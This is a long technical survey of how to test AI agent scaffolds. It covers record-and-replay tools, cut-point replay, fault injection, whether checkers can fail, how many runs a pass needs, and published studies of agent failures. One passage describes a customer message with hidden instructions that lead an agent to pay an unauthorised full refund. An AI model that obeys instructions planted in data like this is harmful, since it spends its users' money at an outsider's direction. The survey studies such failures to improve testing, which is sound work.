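OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents a seed parameter that makes the server try to return the same reply to the same request, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee this and has deprecated the parameter. Each reply can also include a fingerprint that lets developers detect changes to the server's configuration, which OpenAI said in 2023 might happen a few times a year. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

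A tester can't set the temperature to zero on some models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject the setting too.

Choosing a dated version of a model protects against some silent changes, but only while the provider keeps that version running. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to use OpenAI's API to check how often that model repeats a refund after a timeout. A developer who saved the model's replies can still use them to test the scaffold.

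### Record and replay

Saving a model's replies avoids the need for a deterministic model. In Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, the method works as follows:

1. The developer marks every boundary, a point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses between paths.
2. During a run, the software saves the input and output of each call at a boundary, along with details such as the model version. It numbers the calls, so the third call to the model becomes `agent[3]`.
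3. In a replay, the scaffold starts again from the beginning, but each boundary returns its saved output instead of contacting the model or tool.
4. If the scaffold makes more or fewer calls at a boundary than the recording contains, the replay stops with an error.

The recording takes little time or space. Chronicle added a median of 23 microseconds to each call, which is negligible compared with a model call that takes hundreds of milliseconds or more.

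In a full replay, every boundary returns its saved output, so the only code that runs is the scaffold's code between the boundaries, such as the code that reads a tool call and builds the next request. This can reveal, for example, that a new version of the scaffold attaches a tool result to the wrong call, but it can't test code inside a boundary, because that code never runs.

Suppose a recording of the double refund contains two requests for the same refund, with a timeout after the first and "paid" after the second. A developer repairs the refund tool so that the idempotency key comes from the approval, then runs a full replay. The replay again returns "timeout" and "paid" without running the refund tool, so the repaired version looks the same as the broken one.

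A recording must also cover everything that can vary. If the developer forgets to mark a function that reads the clock, the function runs live during the replay and may return something different. Chronicle also doesn't record tool calls that run in parallel, and it checks the number of calls at each boundary but not their order across boundaries. It can't yet raise a recorded exception again. Many programs report a timeout as an exception, so a tester may need to inject the timeout again during the replay.

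### Running part of the recording live

Chronicle's main feature is cut-point replay, which runs chosen boundaries live and takes the rest from the recording. For the double refund, the tester would take the model's two requests from the recording, run the refund tool live against a simulated bank, and discard the bank's first reply again. The broken version refunds 80 and the repaired one refunds 40. With either version, the model would receive a timeout and then "paid", so its recorded replies still fit.

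Chawla and Koul tested this on six small agents, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call. Each incident began with an unsafe tool:

| Incident | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Refund | The tool used the order number as the amount |
| Invoice | It sent the wrong currency |
| Trade | It sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, for a request of about $1,000 |
| Email | It wrote to too many people |
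| Payout | It paid a substituted account |
| Deletion | It removed a production file |

Each incident also had a repaired tool and a harmlessly reworded version. The cut-point tests failed on all six unsafe tools and passed on all the others. A baseline that took every output from the recording failed on all three versions because it always returned the unsafe result.

The researchers then made 192 small artificial changes, or mutants, to the repaired tools. With the recorded inputs, 110 of these made no difference that any test could detect. The cut-point tests detected 51 of the remaining 82, including every mutant that let the recorded unsafe action through. The 31 they missed changed only parts of the output that the tests deliberately ignored. The baseline detected no mutants because it never runs the tools.

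Those 110 mutants also show the weakness of using a single incident as a test. A recorded refund of one amount can't reveal an error in how the tool handles a different amount, but a generator can produce tests with many amounts.

The experiment simulated all the model calls. Chronicle repeated every recorded run identically in 20 attempts, but this only shows that the replay software works, because a simulated model would have given the same replies anyway. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so the perfect score on the six incidents doesn't measure how many real bugs the method would catch.

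Running a tool live during a replay can repeat its side effects. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, the manual for the replay system Kitaru, warns that a replayed refund "refunds the card again" under the default setting, which sends tool calls to the real services. Kitaru may also run a replay twice if the network loses the server's response and the developer retries the command that starts the replay.

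### A fault that the recording doesn't contain

A tester often wants to use a recording of a successful run to find out what would have happened if something had gone wrong. Suppose the recording contains these steps:

1. The model requests a refund of 40 for order 7.
2. The bank pays, and the scaffold reports "paid" to the model.
3. The model tells the customer that the refund is complete.

The tester now discards the bank's reply in the second step, and the scaffold reports a timeout to the model instead. The third step in the recording is the model's reply to a prompt that ended in "paid", so it doesn't show how the model would have replied to a timeout.

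A replay system that matches calls only by their number will use the old reply even if the prompt has changed. The agent then announces a completed refund, the run ends with one payment of 40, and the test passes. This pass is meaningless because the double refund happens only if the model makes a second request. The system should compare the new prompt with the recorded one and treat any difference as a divergence. The tester can then stop the run, call a live model or supply a scripted reply.

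**Stopping** the test at the first model call after the fault keeps every part of the result exact. The test still covers whatever the scaffold does before that call, which can include serious failures. In Li's experiments, a layer around the tools retried timed-out requests before reporting the timeout to the model. This test would catch those duplicate requests but not the double refund. The tester should record a stopped run as incomplete, not as a pass.

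**A live model** gives a real example of what can happen next, but only one per attempt. The tester also needs to put the outside services into the right state. If the simulated bank doesn't contain the first payment, a second request will bring the total to 40 instead of 80, and the checker will miss the violation. The tester can prevent this by running the recorded tool calls against the simulated bank before the live model takes over.

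Some providers restrict how a recorded conversation can continue. Newer Claude models return blocks containing their reasoning, and the scaffold sends these back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block stops working if the scaffold changes the system prompt, the tool list or any message before it. The server then either rejects the request or drops the block, in which case the model continues without that reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, applies this check for every account.

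A fault in the newest tool result doesn't cause this problem, because all the reasoning blocks come before it, but removing passwords or personal data from a recording does. Chronicle removes such data before it stores anything, which protects privacy but could prevent a tester from continuing the conversation with its original reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 and several other models also tie each block to the account where the original run took place, along with any accounts linked to it. If a tester continues the conversation from an unrelated account, the server drops the blocks without returning an error. The response lists the dropped blocks, and the tester should check that list before treating the run as a fair test of the model.

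If the tester replaces the model's output with a scripted reply, such as a second refund request after a timeout, the rest of the run is exactly repeatable, but the result applies only to that reply.

| Response to a divergence | If the run violates an invariant | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The scaffold mishandled the fault without further model replies | Later steps remain untested |
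| Call a live model | This model and scaffold can fail together | One continuation was safe |
| Use a scripted reply | The scaffold fails if a model gives this reply | The scaffold handled this reply safely |

The best choice is often to use a live model and a recording together. A tester can run the live model repeatedly until one continuation violates an invariant, which may take many model calls, and then save that continuation. The new recording contains the timeout and the model's second request, so it can serve as a permanent test of the scaffold without calling the model again.

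An agent may also make a tool call during replay that the recording doesn't contain. In Kitaru, the tester can have the replay fail, return a prepared answer or return an error. Returning an error lets the run continue but adds a fault that the tester may not have meant to study, so the agent might fail because of that error rather than the change under test.

ZenML recommends replaying a run without changes before trying a modified version. If the unchanged replay doesn't reproduce the original behaviour, the developer should stop and find out why. This is sensible, but ZenML goes too far when it attributes any difference after a successful reproduction to the change, because Kitaru can rerun the agent with live model calls, whose outputs can vary. Suppose a failure occurs in 70% of runs and the change has no effect on it. In 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of comparisons, the unchanged replay will fail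 and the modified one will pass, making a useless repair look successful.

### Finding the decision that led to a failure

Replaying the same steps doesn't show which of them caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) finds the cause by changing one step at a time. The software keeps all the steps before a chosen point, has the model decide again at that point, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this several times and calculates how often the run still fails.

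In one of Shah's examples, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a full refund. The agent first looks up the order, then decides to pay the refund, makes the payment and confirms it to the customer. The payment only carries out the earlier decision, and the confirmation comes too late to change anything. If the model makes that decision again, however, the agent may refuse.

Repeating an early step also repeats all the later ones. If the agent starts again from the harmless lookup, it gets another chance to refuse the refund, so the lookup will seem to have caused the failure. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome. After that step, the agent is committed to the bad outcome.

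When a failure needs two bad decisions, the software measures each step's average contribution across different combinations of fixed and repeated steps. In an artificial test where a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, it gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to a third step. Shah validated the method on artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is still uncertain. The method can also require many model calls. Testing each step of a 30-step run 50 times would take 1,500 continuations.

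Because a hosted model may not repeat its decisions, Shah's software reports an action-match rate, which measures how often the model takes the same action in a replay as in the recording. This is more useful than comparing text, because two differently worded replies can request the same refund. The paper gives no measured value for this rate, so it doesn't show how well hosted models reproduce their actions. It reports that a local model with a fixed seed, working on one request at a time, replayed exactly.

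The method is also less suited to finding scaffold defects. It can change the model's decision, a tool result, the conversation or the model itself, but not the scaffold's code. In the double refund, it would probably select the model's decision to request the refund again, since a different decision prevents the second payment. A developer might then add an instruction not to repeat refunds. The failure would become less common, but the scaffold would still pay twice whenever the model ignored the instruction. A cut-point replay with the repaired refund tool would show that the code change prevents the second payment.

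### Exact replay and rates

If a scaffold breaks a rule given a fixed set of model replies, a tester can replay the violation exactly. Such violations include duplicate payments caused by a changing key, results attached to the wrong call, late log entries, and actions that run without approval. The replies can come from a seeded generator or a recording of a real model. The tester also has to control the clock, the order of parallel calls, and the outside services, or the run may change even with the same replies.

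A tester can also replay a run exactly with a real model by using the same hardware and software, batch-invariant inference, a fixed seed and identical requests. A new timestamp or random ID in the prompt can change the reply, and so can a repair to the scaffold that rewords an error message. A deterministic model is therefore useful for repeating a failure, but less useful for checking a repair that changes what the model reads.

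The tester can only estimate how often a hosted model will make a dangerous request, by running the same situation many times. A deterministic model also has to be run with many seeds, because one seed shows just one of the replies it could give. Repeated runs are also needed to measure errors that involve no scaffold defect, such as booking the wrong city or misreading an ambiguous request. A recording can preserve one example of such an error, but replaying it can't show whether a new instruction makes the error less frequent, because the replay returns the old decision every time.

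The double refund requires two kinds of test. The tester measures how often the model requests the refund again after a timeout, and replays a saved request to check that the scaffold doesn't issue a second refund. Once the scaffold is repaired, the replay should pass every time. The model will probably still repeat its request as often as before, because it gets the same timeout message.

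## What a passed or failed test shows

Suppose a tester runs the refund agent 300 times with an injector that should discard the bank's first reply, and the checker finds no double refund. The scaffold may be safe, but it's also possible that in many of those runs the agent never contacted the bank, so there was no reply to discard. Or the checker may have compared the refund with a figure that the bug itself had changed. A reported violation can also be wrong, since checkers sometimes misread runs. The tester has to rule out these errors before counting the runs as evidence.

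### Faults that never struck

*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of the cloud software OpenStack, calls a fault activated if the test reaches the point of injection and dormant otherwise. An activated fault may not cause a failure, because a program can catch the error and undo the operation, as a good scaffold should. A dormant fault doesn't test the scaffold's response, so a run without a violation is evidence that the scaffold is safe only if the fault was activated.

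With a real model, whether a planned fault occurs depends partly on what the model does. When Iannillo and colleagues injected faults into MCP tools, 55 of the 450 runs with planned faults received none. In 29 of them the agent never called a tool, and in the other 26 the injector had drawn an intermittent fault that never occurred. Leaving out all 55 raises the average loss in task score from 60% to 67%. A tester should give both figures, because the first describes agents working under this mixture of faults and the second describes only runs in which a fault occurred. The 55 runs were also not a random sample, since the same agents had scored lower on the same tasks even without faults (7.61 against 8.15 for the rest).

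The agent's behaviour also changes which faults occur. Permanently incorrect output made up 12.5% of the planned mixture but 28.9% of the faults that occurred. An agent that receives a wrong result without an error message tends to keep calling tools, and each call adds another fault.

If an injector adds a fault to each call with a fixed probability, long tasks may also look less reliable than short ones only because they encounter more faults. At the 17.5% rate that Gupta used, a run with three calls has a 56% chance of encountering no faults (0.825³), and a run with ten calls has a 15% chance.

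Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, used two sources to confirm that a fault struck. Their injector logged each fault separately from the agent's own records, and a program then compared the run with a fault-free run of the same task. For example, an oversized reply had to be more than 1.3 times as long as the normal one. The comparison worked for a 15-second delay in a tool's reply, which lengthened the call by a median of 15.0 seconds. It didn't work for the same delay in a message between agents, which changed the time by anything from −3 to +26 seconds because the receiving agent's own work varied so much. In such cases only the injector's log can show that the fault struck. If that log is missing, the result is unknown, which is how Xu classed 500 trials on each platform.

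A fault can also occur at the wrong time. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would notice that a clinic appointment had moved to a new location after the agent read the old one. If the change had come before the agent opened the page, the agent would never have had outdated information, and a correct booking would not have shown that it could notice the change. The software therefore logs when it sends the page, when the model receives it and when the change takes place. Before any agent is tested, a scripted agent has to solve the task and a deliberately careless one has to fail it. If the software can't complete one of these checks, it reports a monitor error instead of a pass.

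These precautions make extreme results easier to believe. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on none of 16 clinic tasks when the booking page showed nothing extra, on two when the page reminded it to check the source, and on 15 when the page showed the new location. The 15 successes show that the tasks were solvable, which makes a broken test a less likely explanation for the zero.

### Checkers that cannot fail

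A tester might write the invariant "the bank never pays more than the approved amount" and get the approved amount by calling one of the scaffold's own functions. Suppose a bug makes this function return 400 for an approval of 40. The scaffold pays 400, and the checker reports no violation because it also gets 400 as the limit. No generated input can expose the bug through this check, because the bug changes both sides of the comparison.

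Canedo (2026, *Oracles That Cannot Fail*) measured the effect in an air traffic simulator, where waiting aircraft fly an oval of a known width. One planted bug changed a speed from 230 to 200 knots and made the oval 24% narrower. The test allowed a deviation of only 6% but still passed, because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turning function at the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected width from published procedures instead, the tests caught eight more of 46 planted bugs. After the opposite change, a sound test of another feature caught four fewer of 19. The numbers come from one program by one author, but a scaffold's checker would fail for the same reason if it calculated expected results with the scaffold's own code.

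Canedo found that the tested code can also influence a checker through its tolerance, the conditions under which it applies, and the generator that sets up the test. The generator is easy to overlook. If it gets the list of tools that need approval from the scaffold and tests only those, a bug that removes the payment tool from the list also removes it from the tests, so the tester needs a separate list.

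### Planted bugs

The direct way to find out whether a checker can fail is to plant a bug it should catch, though one bug is rarely enough. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a developer who recreated known failures and confirmed that the matching tests failed, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Joshi planted small mistakes in Crewroom for the same reason.

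Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, examined eleven checks for a program that displays several agent conversations at once and receives events that may arrive twice or out of order. All eleven checks passed on a correct version, and eight failed on a version with every kind of defect. Most checkers are never tested much further than this. Xu and Tao then planted a single bug by removing the code that ignores an event whose identifier has already appeared. All eleven checks still passed. The missing code made no difference because a second safeguard rejected the repeated events, whose sequence numbers were old.

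The repaired refund scaffold has a similar overlap. Its check for used approvals hides a planted bug in the idempotency key unless the bank's reply is lost.

Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, froze the set, and had someone who had designed none of the test inputs specify ten more bugs. The checks caught five. The researchers then compared the program's internal state with the correct version at every step to find out why the others had escaped:

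- **Three bugs never made a difference.** One treated conversation names as identical if they differed only in capital letters, and no test used such names.
- **Two bugs corrupted the internal state, but nothing a check could see.** One made the program remember only the latest event identifier, and no test repeated an event after a different one had arrived.

A stricter check on the same inputs could have caught only the last two. The researchers instead wrote five new inputs, predicted which bug each would expose, and reused the old checks. All five predictions were right, which supports their explanation. But this doesn't show that the larger set of inputs would catch other bugs, because the researchers chose the new inputs after studying these five bugs. We also can't estimate the share of ordinary bugs that would escape from the fact that five of the ten did, because the person who specified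 the ten was trying to get past the checks.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), a checker for agents' tools did far worse on a small demonstration domain, where it missed 225 of 229 planted changes that altered a tool's behaviour. No rule covered 119 of the missed changes. A rule covered another 86, but the test never brought the tool into a state where the change would show. The other 20 crashed the checker before it produced a result. A test program that reports "no violations found" after such a crash would record a bug as a pass.

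Test results also depend on the kind of bug planted. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) tested the official checks of a benchmark for GPU code. The checks caught 91% of textbook changes, such as replacing a plus with a minus, but missed 27.8% of bugs in coordinating parallel work and 78.6% of bugs in numerical precision. Scaffold testers should therefore plant bugs that crashes and retries expose, such as a log entry written too late or a key that changes after a restart, as well as altered numbers.

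### The scaffold's log and the outside state

A checker that reads only the scaffold's log can miss a duplicate charge or report a correct outcome as a failure. In 25 of Xu's trials, the outside service carried out the action exactly once, but the full configuration never recorded it as finished because it couldn't save its evidence. A checker that relied on the log would have reported a missing effect.

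Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, based every verdict on the state of a simulated service and a separate trace, never on the agent's final message. The trace had separate entries for accepting a request, making its effect permanent, generating a reply and losing that reply. A checker can use these entries to tell a lost request from a lost reply, which the scaffold can't do. Before collecting any results, Wang also tested the detectors on known violations and known safe runs to check that they caught the violations without flagging the safe runs.

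Kadu and colleagues tested their own evidence checks by corrupting the records of finished runs. Of 39 corrupted runs generated by outsiders, the full procedure caught 25 and missed 14, while simple log checks caught four.

The outside record can also be wrong, particularly if the same developer wrote the scaffold and the simulated service. If a simulated bank stored only the latest refund for each order, a double refund would look like a single one. The tester can check for this by sending the bank two refunds for one order directly, without an agent, and confirming that the checker counts both.

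### Did the agent ignore the evidence?

The outside state shows that an agent acted on false information, but not why. It's tempting to conclude that the agent ignored evidence it had. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, investigated when a fault-injection test can support this conclusion. They used the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, five agents built on models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four faults:

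- **Return date:** The tool's reply moves a return flight to an earlier date.
- **Payment source:** The reply gives the wrong kind of payment method.
- **Item option:** The reply shows a different version of the product the customer ordered.
- **Suppressed write:** The tool reports that it has changed a reservation, but the reservation stays the same.

The study includes 120 cases, 30 for each fault. In every case, the agent could discover the error by normal means before using the false information. Each agent attempted a case with a fault only after it had solved the same task without one. There were 1,191 such runs, and the fault occurred in 1,189 of them.

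For each run, the researchers located two moments. T_E is when the agent has received enough evidence to contradict the false information, and T_S is when it first uses the fact in question, for example in a message to the customer. The evidence arrives

- before use if T_E < T_S,
- late if T_S < T_E < ∞,
- never if T_E = ∞.

The evidence has to contradict the specific claim. If the agent looked up the reservation before trying to change it, that lookup can't show that the change failed. An agent may also use a fact without making a mistake, by mentioning it cautiously or correctly. The researchers say an agent adopts the fault if it treats the false information as true at least once.

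The main analysis takes each agent's first run on each case. For the suppressed write, it contains 141 runs, and in 101 of them the agent adopted the false report:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that adopted the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before it used the report | 57 | 17 |
| After it used the report | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

Only the 17 runs support a claim that the agent ignored evidence. In the 27, the agent had already told the customer about the change, or acted on it, before the contradiction appeared. In the other 57 adopting runs, the agent never saw a contradiction. Those agents may deserve criticism for not checking, but that is a different weakness and needs a different remedy. A scaffold that automatically looked up the reservation after every change would have given them the evidence. It might not have helped in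 the 17 runs where the agent had the evidence and still got it wrong.

To measure how agents treat contradictions, the denominator must also include only the runs where they saw the contradiction before they could adopt the false report. The agents adopted the report in 72% of all 141 runs, but in only 30% of the runs where they saw the contradiction first (17 of 57). Two of the five agents account for 54 of those 57 runs, so the 30% mostly describes them. The agent built on DeepSeek-v4-pro adopted the false report in all 30 of its runs but never saw the contradiction beforehand, so its failures provide no evidence about how it treats contradictions.

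The other faults gave different results. Agents adopted a wrong return date in all 149 runs, even though the same reply contained the outbound date that contradicted it. They adopted the wrong payment source in 89 of 150 runs, again with the evidence in the same reply. They adopted the wrong item option in 15 of 25 runs when the evidence came early and in 32 of 33 when it came late.

Small details of the tools can affect when evidence arrives. In a matched test of the suppressed write, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again. Runs in which evidence arrived before use fell from 54 of 115 to none, and runs that adopted the false report rose from 76 to all 115. Arrival also varied by chance, with repeated runs falling into different categories in 11 of 89 combinations of case and agent.

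A later correction is also a separate result. By the end, the agent no longer endorsed the false report in 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, but it still endorsed the report in 14 of the 17 runs with early evidence. These counts don't measure whether the agent repaired anything it had already done.

### Automated judges and mined invariants

Reading hundreds of runs by hand is slow, so He and colleagues also tested whether software could do it. Three people independently labelled 120 runs with faults, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The labels show when an agent adopted the false information and the step at which it first relied on that information. The researchers compared several automated methods with these labels and used 40 fault-free runs to check for false alarms.

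One method used a language model as a judge, either with general instructions or with an explanation of what would contradict the injected fault. Another adapted AgentRx, an existing tool for diagnosing agent failures. A third used mined invariants, which are regularities that a program extracts from normal data and treats as rules. The F1 score in the table has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of adopting runs that a method flagged with the share of its flags that were right.

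| Method | F1 | Exact first step found | False flags on faulted runs without adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, general instructions | 0.64 | 34% | 15 of 22 |
| Judge, fault explained | 0.82 | 49% | 16 of 20 |
| AgentRx, adapted | 0.82 | 51% | 16 of 30 |
| Mined invariants | 0.77 | 0% | 29 of 32 |

An F1 of 0.82 is weak here because the agents had adopted the fault in 88 of the 120 runs. A program that flagged all 120 without reading them would score 0.85, better than any method in the table.

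The last column shows why. The mined invariants raised no false alarms on the 40 fault-free runs, but they flagged nearly every run that contained a fault, even when the agent had handled it correctly. They detect the injected fault, which the tester already knows about. Their alarms were often within one step of the agent's first mistake but never at the same step, which is too imprecise to show whether evidence came before or after the mistake.

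The adapted AgentRx also missed some kinds of adopting runs far more often than others. It found 93% of those with early evidence and 90% of those with late evidence, but only 9% of those in which the agent never saw a contradiction. This last group is the largest for the suppressed write, so a tester who relied on the tool would badly underestimate how often agents accept a false success report. AgentCheck's judge may err in the other direction by flagging too many runs, so Mazumder and Lia treat its rate as an upper bound.

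The tester should therefore use a program to check whatever can be observed directly, such as whether the reservation changed. If a judge has to interpret text, the tester should compare its verdicts with human labels on the exact question it will be used to answer, separately for each kind of run.

### How many runs a pass needs

A pass is weaker evidence than a violation, and its strength depends on the number of runs. If a violation has probability p in each independent run, the probability that n runs all miss it is

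(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a 1% chance of violating an invariant, a tester needs 299 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. With 100 runs, the chance is only 63%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate after a clean result. If n runs contain no violation, the 95% upper limit is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 runs produce no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day could still make ten double payments daily at that rate.

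Only runs in which the relevant fault occurred count toward n. If each run makes three calls and each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, about 132 of 300 runs will contain a fault, and the limit rises to about 2.3%. If the checker catches only half of the violations, the limit doubles to about 4.5%.

The runs also have to differ. With a scripted model and a fixed seed, 300 repetitions all give the same result and count as one run. A tester who runs all 216 fault schedules for a script has no sampling error for that script.

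It takes more runs to show that a new version is better than the old one. Suppose the old version violates an invariant in 5% of runs and the new one in 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.03² ≈ 585.

A common refinement gives 588, so a tester should plan for about 590 runs of each version. With 50 runs of each, the tester would expect two or three violations from one version and one from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

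### Repeated runs of the same task

These numbers assume independent runs, but testers usually run a few tasks many times. If an agent mishandles a task once, it is more likely to mishandle it again, so the second run adds less information than a run of a new task. Statisticians measure this with the within-task correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks and 1 if they always agree. With m tasks and k runs of each, the runs are worth approximately

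mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 30 tasks, ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, this is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. If none of the 300 runs contains a violation, the upper limit is then about 5%, not 1%. More repetition hardly helps, since even 100 runs of each task would be worth only 59. Running 300 different tasks once each would be worth the full 300. The tester has to assume a value for ρ or take it from earlier tests, because a result with no violations contains no information about it.

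Xu's experiment shows how much the strength of the evidence can depend on whether trials or cases are counted. In 100 trials with lost replies, a simpler configuration repeated effects in 66 and the full configuration in none. If the trials were independent and the configurations equally good, a gap this large would have a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. But the trials reuse only 12 cases. Counted by case, the full configuration did better in eight and tied in four, which gives a probability of about 0.008, or about 0.10 after a strict correction for 13 comparisons. Xu offers the calculation only as an illustration. The mechanism makes a real difference very plausible, but the experimental evidence for it comes from only those 12 cases.

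A simple precaution is to reduce each task to one number before calculating any uncertainty. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) measure how consistently agents behave by calculating a score from all the runs of each task and then measuring how the scores vary across tasks. Wang resampled whole tasks instead of single runs and found that tools with protection against repeated effects cut duplicates by 56.9 percentage points (95% interval 37.5 to 76.4). The interval is wide for 72 pairs of runs because the resampling accounts for repeated runs of the same task.

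### Reliability over several runs

An average rate doesn't show how likely an agent is to handle the same task safely every time. τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For a safety test, a run succeeds if it violates no invariant. By contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a coding agent whose bad attempts a developer can discard, but not an agent whose bad attempts can issue real refunds.

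If c of n runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight safe runs out of ten and k = 3, this gives 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, which is too optimistic on average.

Two agents that are both safe in 90% of runs can have very different pass^10 values. An agent with a 90% chance of being safe in each run, whatever the task, has a pass^10 of only 35%. An agent that is always safe on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth has a pass^10 of 90%. A developer can probably find out what sets the second agent's unsafe tasks apart and keep the agent away from them, whereas the first agent may fail on any task.

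### Paired comparisons

A tester can often compare two versions with fewer runs by giving both the same tasks, starting states and fault schedules. Hard tasks then affect both versions equally, and only the pairs of runs with different results help show which version is better.

Suppose the old scaffold violates an invariant in 10 of 200 runs and the new one in 4 of 200. If the runs are unpaired, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, so the difference could easily be chance. Suppose instead that the runs were paired and the new scaffold failed only where the old one had also failed. The results then differ in six pairs, all favouring the new scaffold. If neither scaffold were better, a split that one-sided would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03.

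A paired test works only if both versions face the same faults. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, injects faults such as a broken link into the network beneath all the interfaces it compares, and uses the same seeds for each. If the injector worked inside one interface, that interface's own protection would affect the fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also describes paired tests with shared seeds, but the seed for each fault depends partly on the method under test, so two methods could face different faults at the same step. A tester who wants exact pairs should leave the method out of the seed.

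In a paired comparison, Iannillo and colleagues found that faults reduced the share of completed runs by 5.8 percentage points for the larger model (p = 0.015) and by 3.6 points for the smaller one (p = 0.039). The data don't show which model was affected more, because the difference between the two reductions is 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to 7.5, which includes zero.

Testing many invariants also raises the risk of a false positive. If a tester compares two equally good versions on ten independent invariants at the 5% level, at least one comparison has about a 40% chance of looking significant. In insurance tasks by Kadu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 went from one success in ten to nine in ten when it saw the current policy again. Even that gain was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for every test in the paper.

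### Tasks and faults outside the sample

Every bound of this kind covers only the tasks and faults that the tester sampled, with the tested versions of the model and scaffold. If the injector never loses the reply after a payment, even a million clean runs give no evidence about whether a lost reply would lead to a double charge. A small change to the tasks can matter just as much. When Raj and colleagues changed the format of function calls from JSON to XML, an agent built on the model Kimi-K2 succeeded on 0.1% of the tasks because it produced malformed XML, although the same calls worked in JSON. A tester who had sampled only JSON tasks could have calculated a narrow, correct interval for the agent's success rate that was useless to a customer whose systems use XML.

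## What published studies of agent failures show

A tester chooses which faults to inject and which invariants to check, and can easily miss the ones that matter most in practice. Collections of real failures can guide that choice. They can also help show how many agent failures an invariant could detect.

### Failures in recorded runs and bug reports

Many later studies build on MAST, the collection of multi-agent failures in which Khan searched for stale reads. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues analysed 150 recorded runs with expert annotators and found 14 kinds of failure. They grouped these into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of results. The annotators agreed well, with a κ of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The researchers also built a language-model judge to help label the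 full collection, which has more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks.

The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 and CodeLlama, so the counts are now mostly of historical interest. The categories remain more useful, although some apply only to one kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents with separate owners, notes that three of the 14 categories require a shared process: lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps. These failures don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

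Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, cover single agents as well as teams. They took 397 failures from research papers. On GitHub, they started with 5,313 issues and proposed code changes, found 467 that contained at least one usable failure, and split these into 1,196 separate failures from 229 projects. One person labelled the records, with a language model as an extra reviewer. A second person then labelled a sample of 230 without seeing the earlier labels, and κ ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. The final taxonomy has 65 types of failure, and the two sources differ sharply:

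| Type of failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An outside tool or API fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The agent runs unsafe code | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| The agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |

Li and colleagues warn that this contrast may reflect which failures people report. A developer notices a broken API at once but may never learn that the agent's plan was poor. The GitHub figures are still a good reason to start fault injection with the tools.

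They also assigned responsibility for each GitHub failure. The agent was responsible for 618 (51.7%), outside conditions for 568 (47.5%), and both for ten. Neither percentage measures the share of scaffold bugs. An outage of an outside service counts as a failure in this taxonomy even if the scaffold handled it perfectly. In a fault-injection test, the outage would be the injected fault, and the tester would judge the scaffold's response. The agent's share also combines model failures with scaffold failures. For example, an agent that keeps repeating a failed call counts as responsible, although a retry limit in the scaffold would end the loop.

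The fixes were also split between changes to the agent and changes elsewhere. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures that arose while agents carried out actions, and 17 had a visible fix. Ten of the 17 were external failures, and developers fixed all of them outside the agent. The other seven were agent failures. Developers fixed four of these in the agent itself and three by changing the configuration, framework or documentation.

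### Bugs in scaffold code

Zhang and colleagues studied 409 framework bugs, all of them defects in code because the study excluded cases where the code worked and the model failed. Most of the bugs were obvious to the user. The program crashed or raised an error in 54% of cases and didn't start properly in another 11%. The root cause was an ordinary programming mistake in 52% of cases, most often failing to handle a particular situation.

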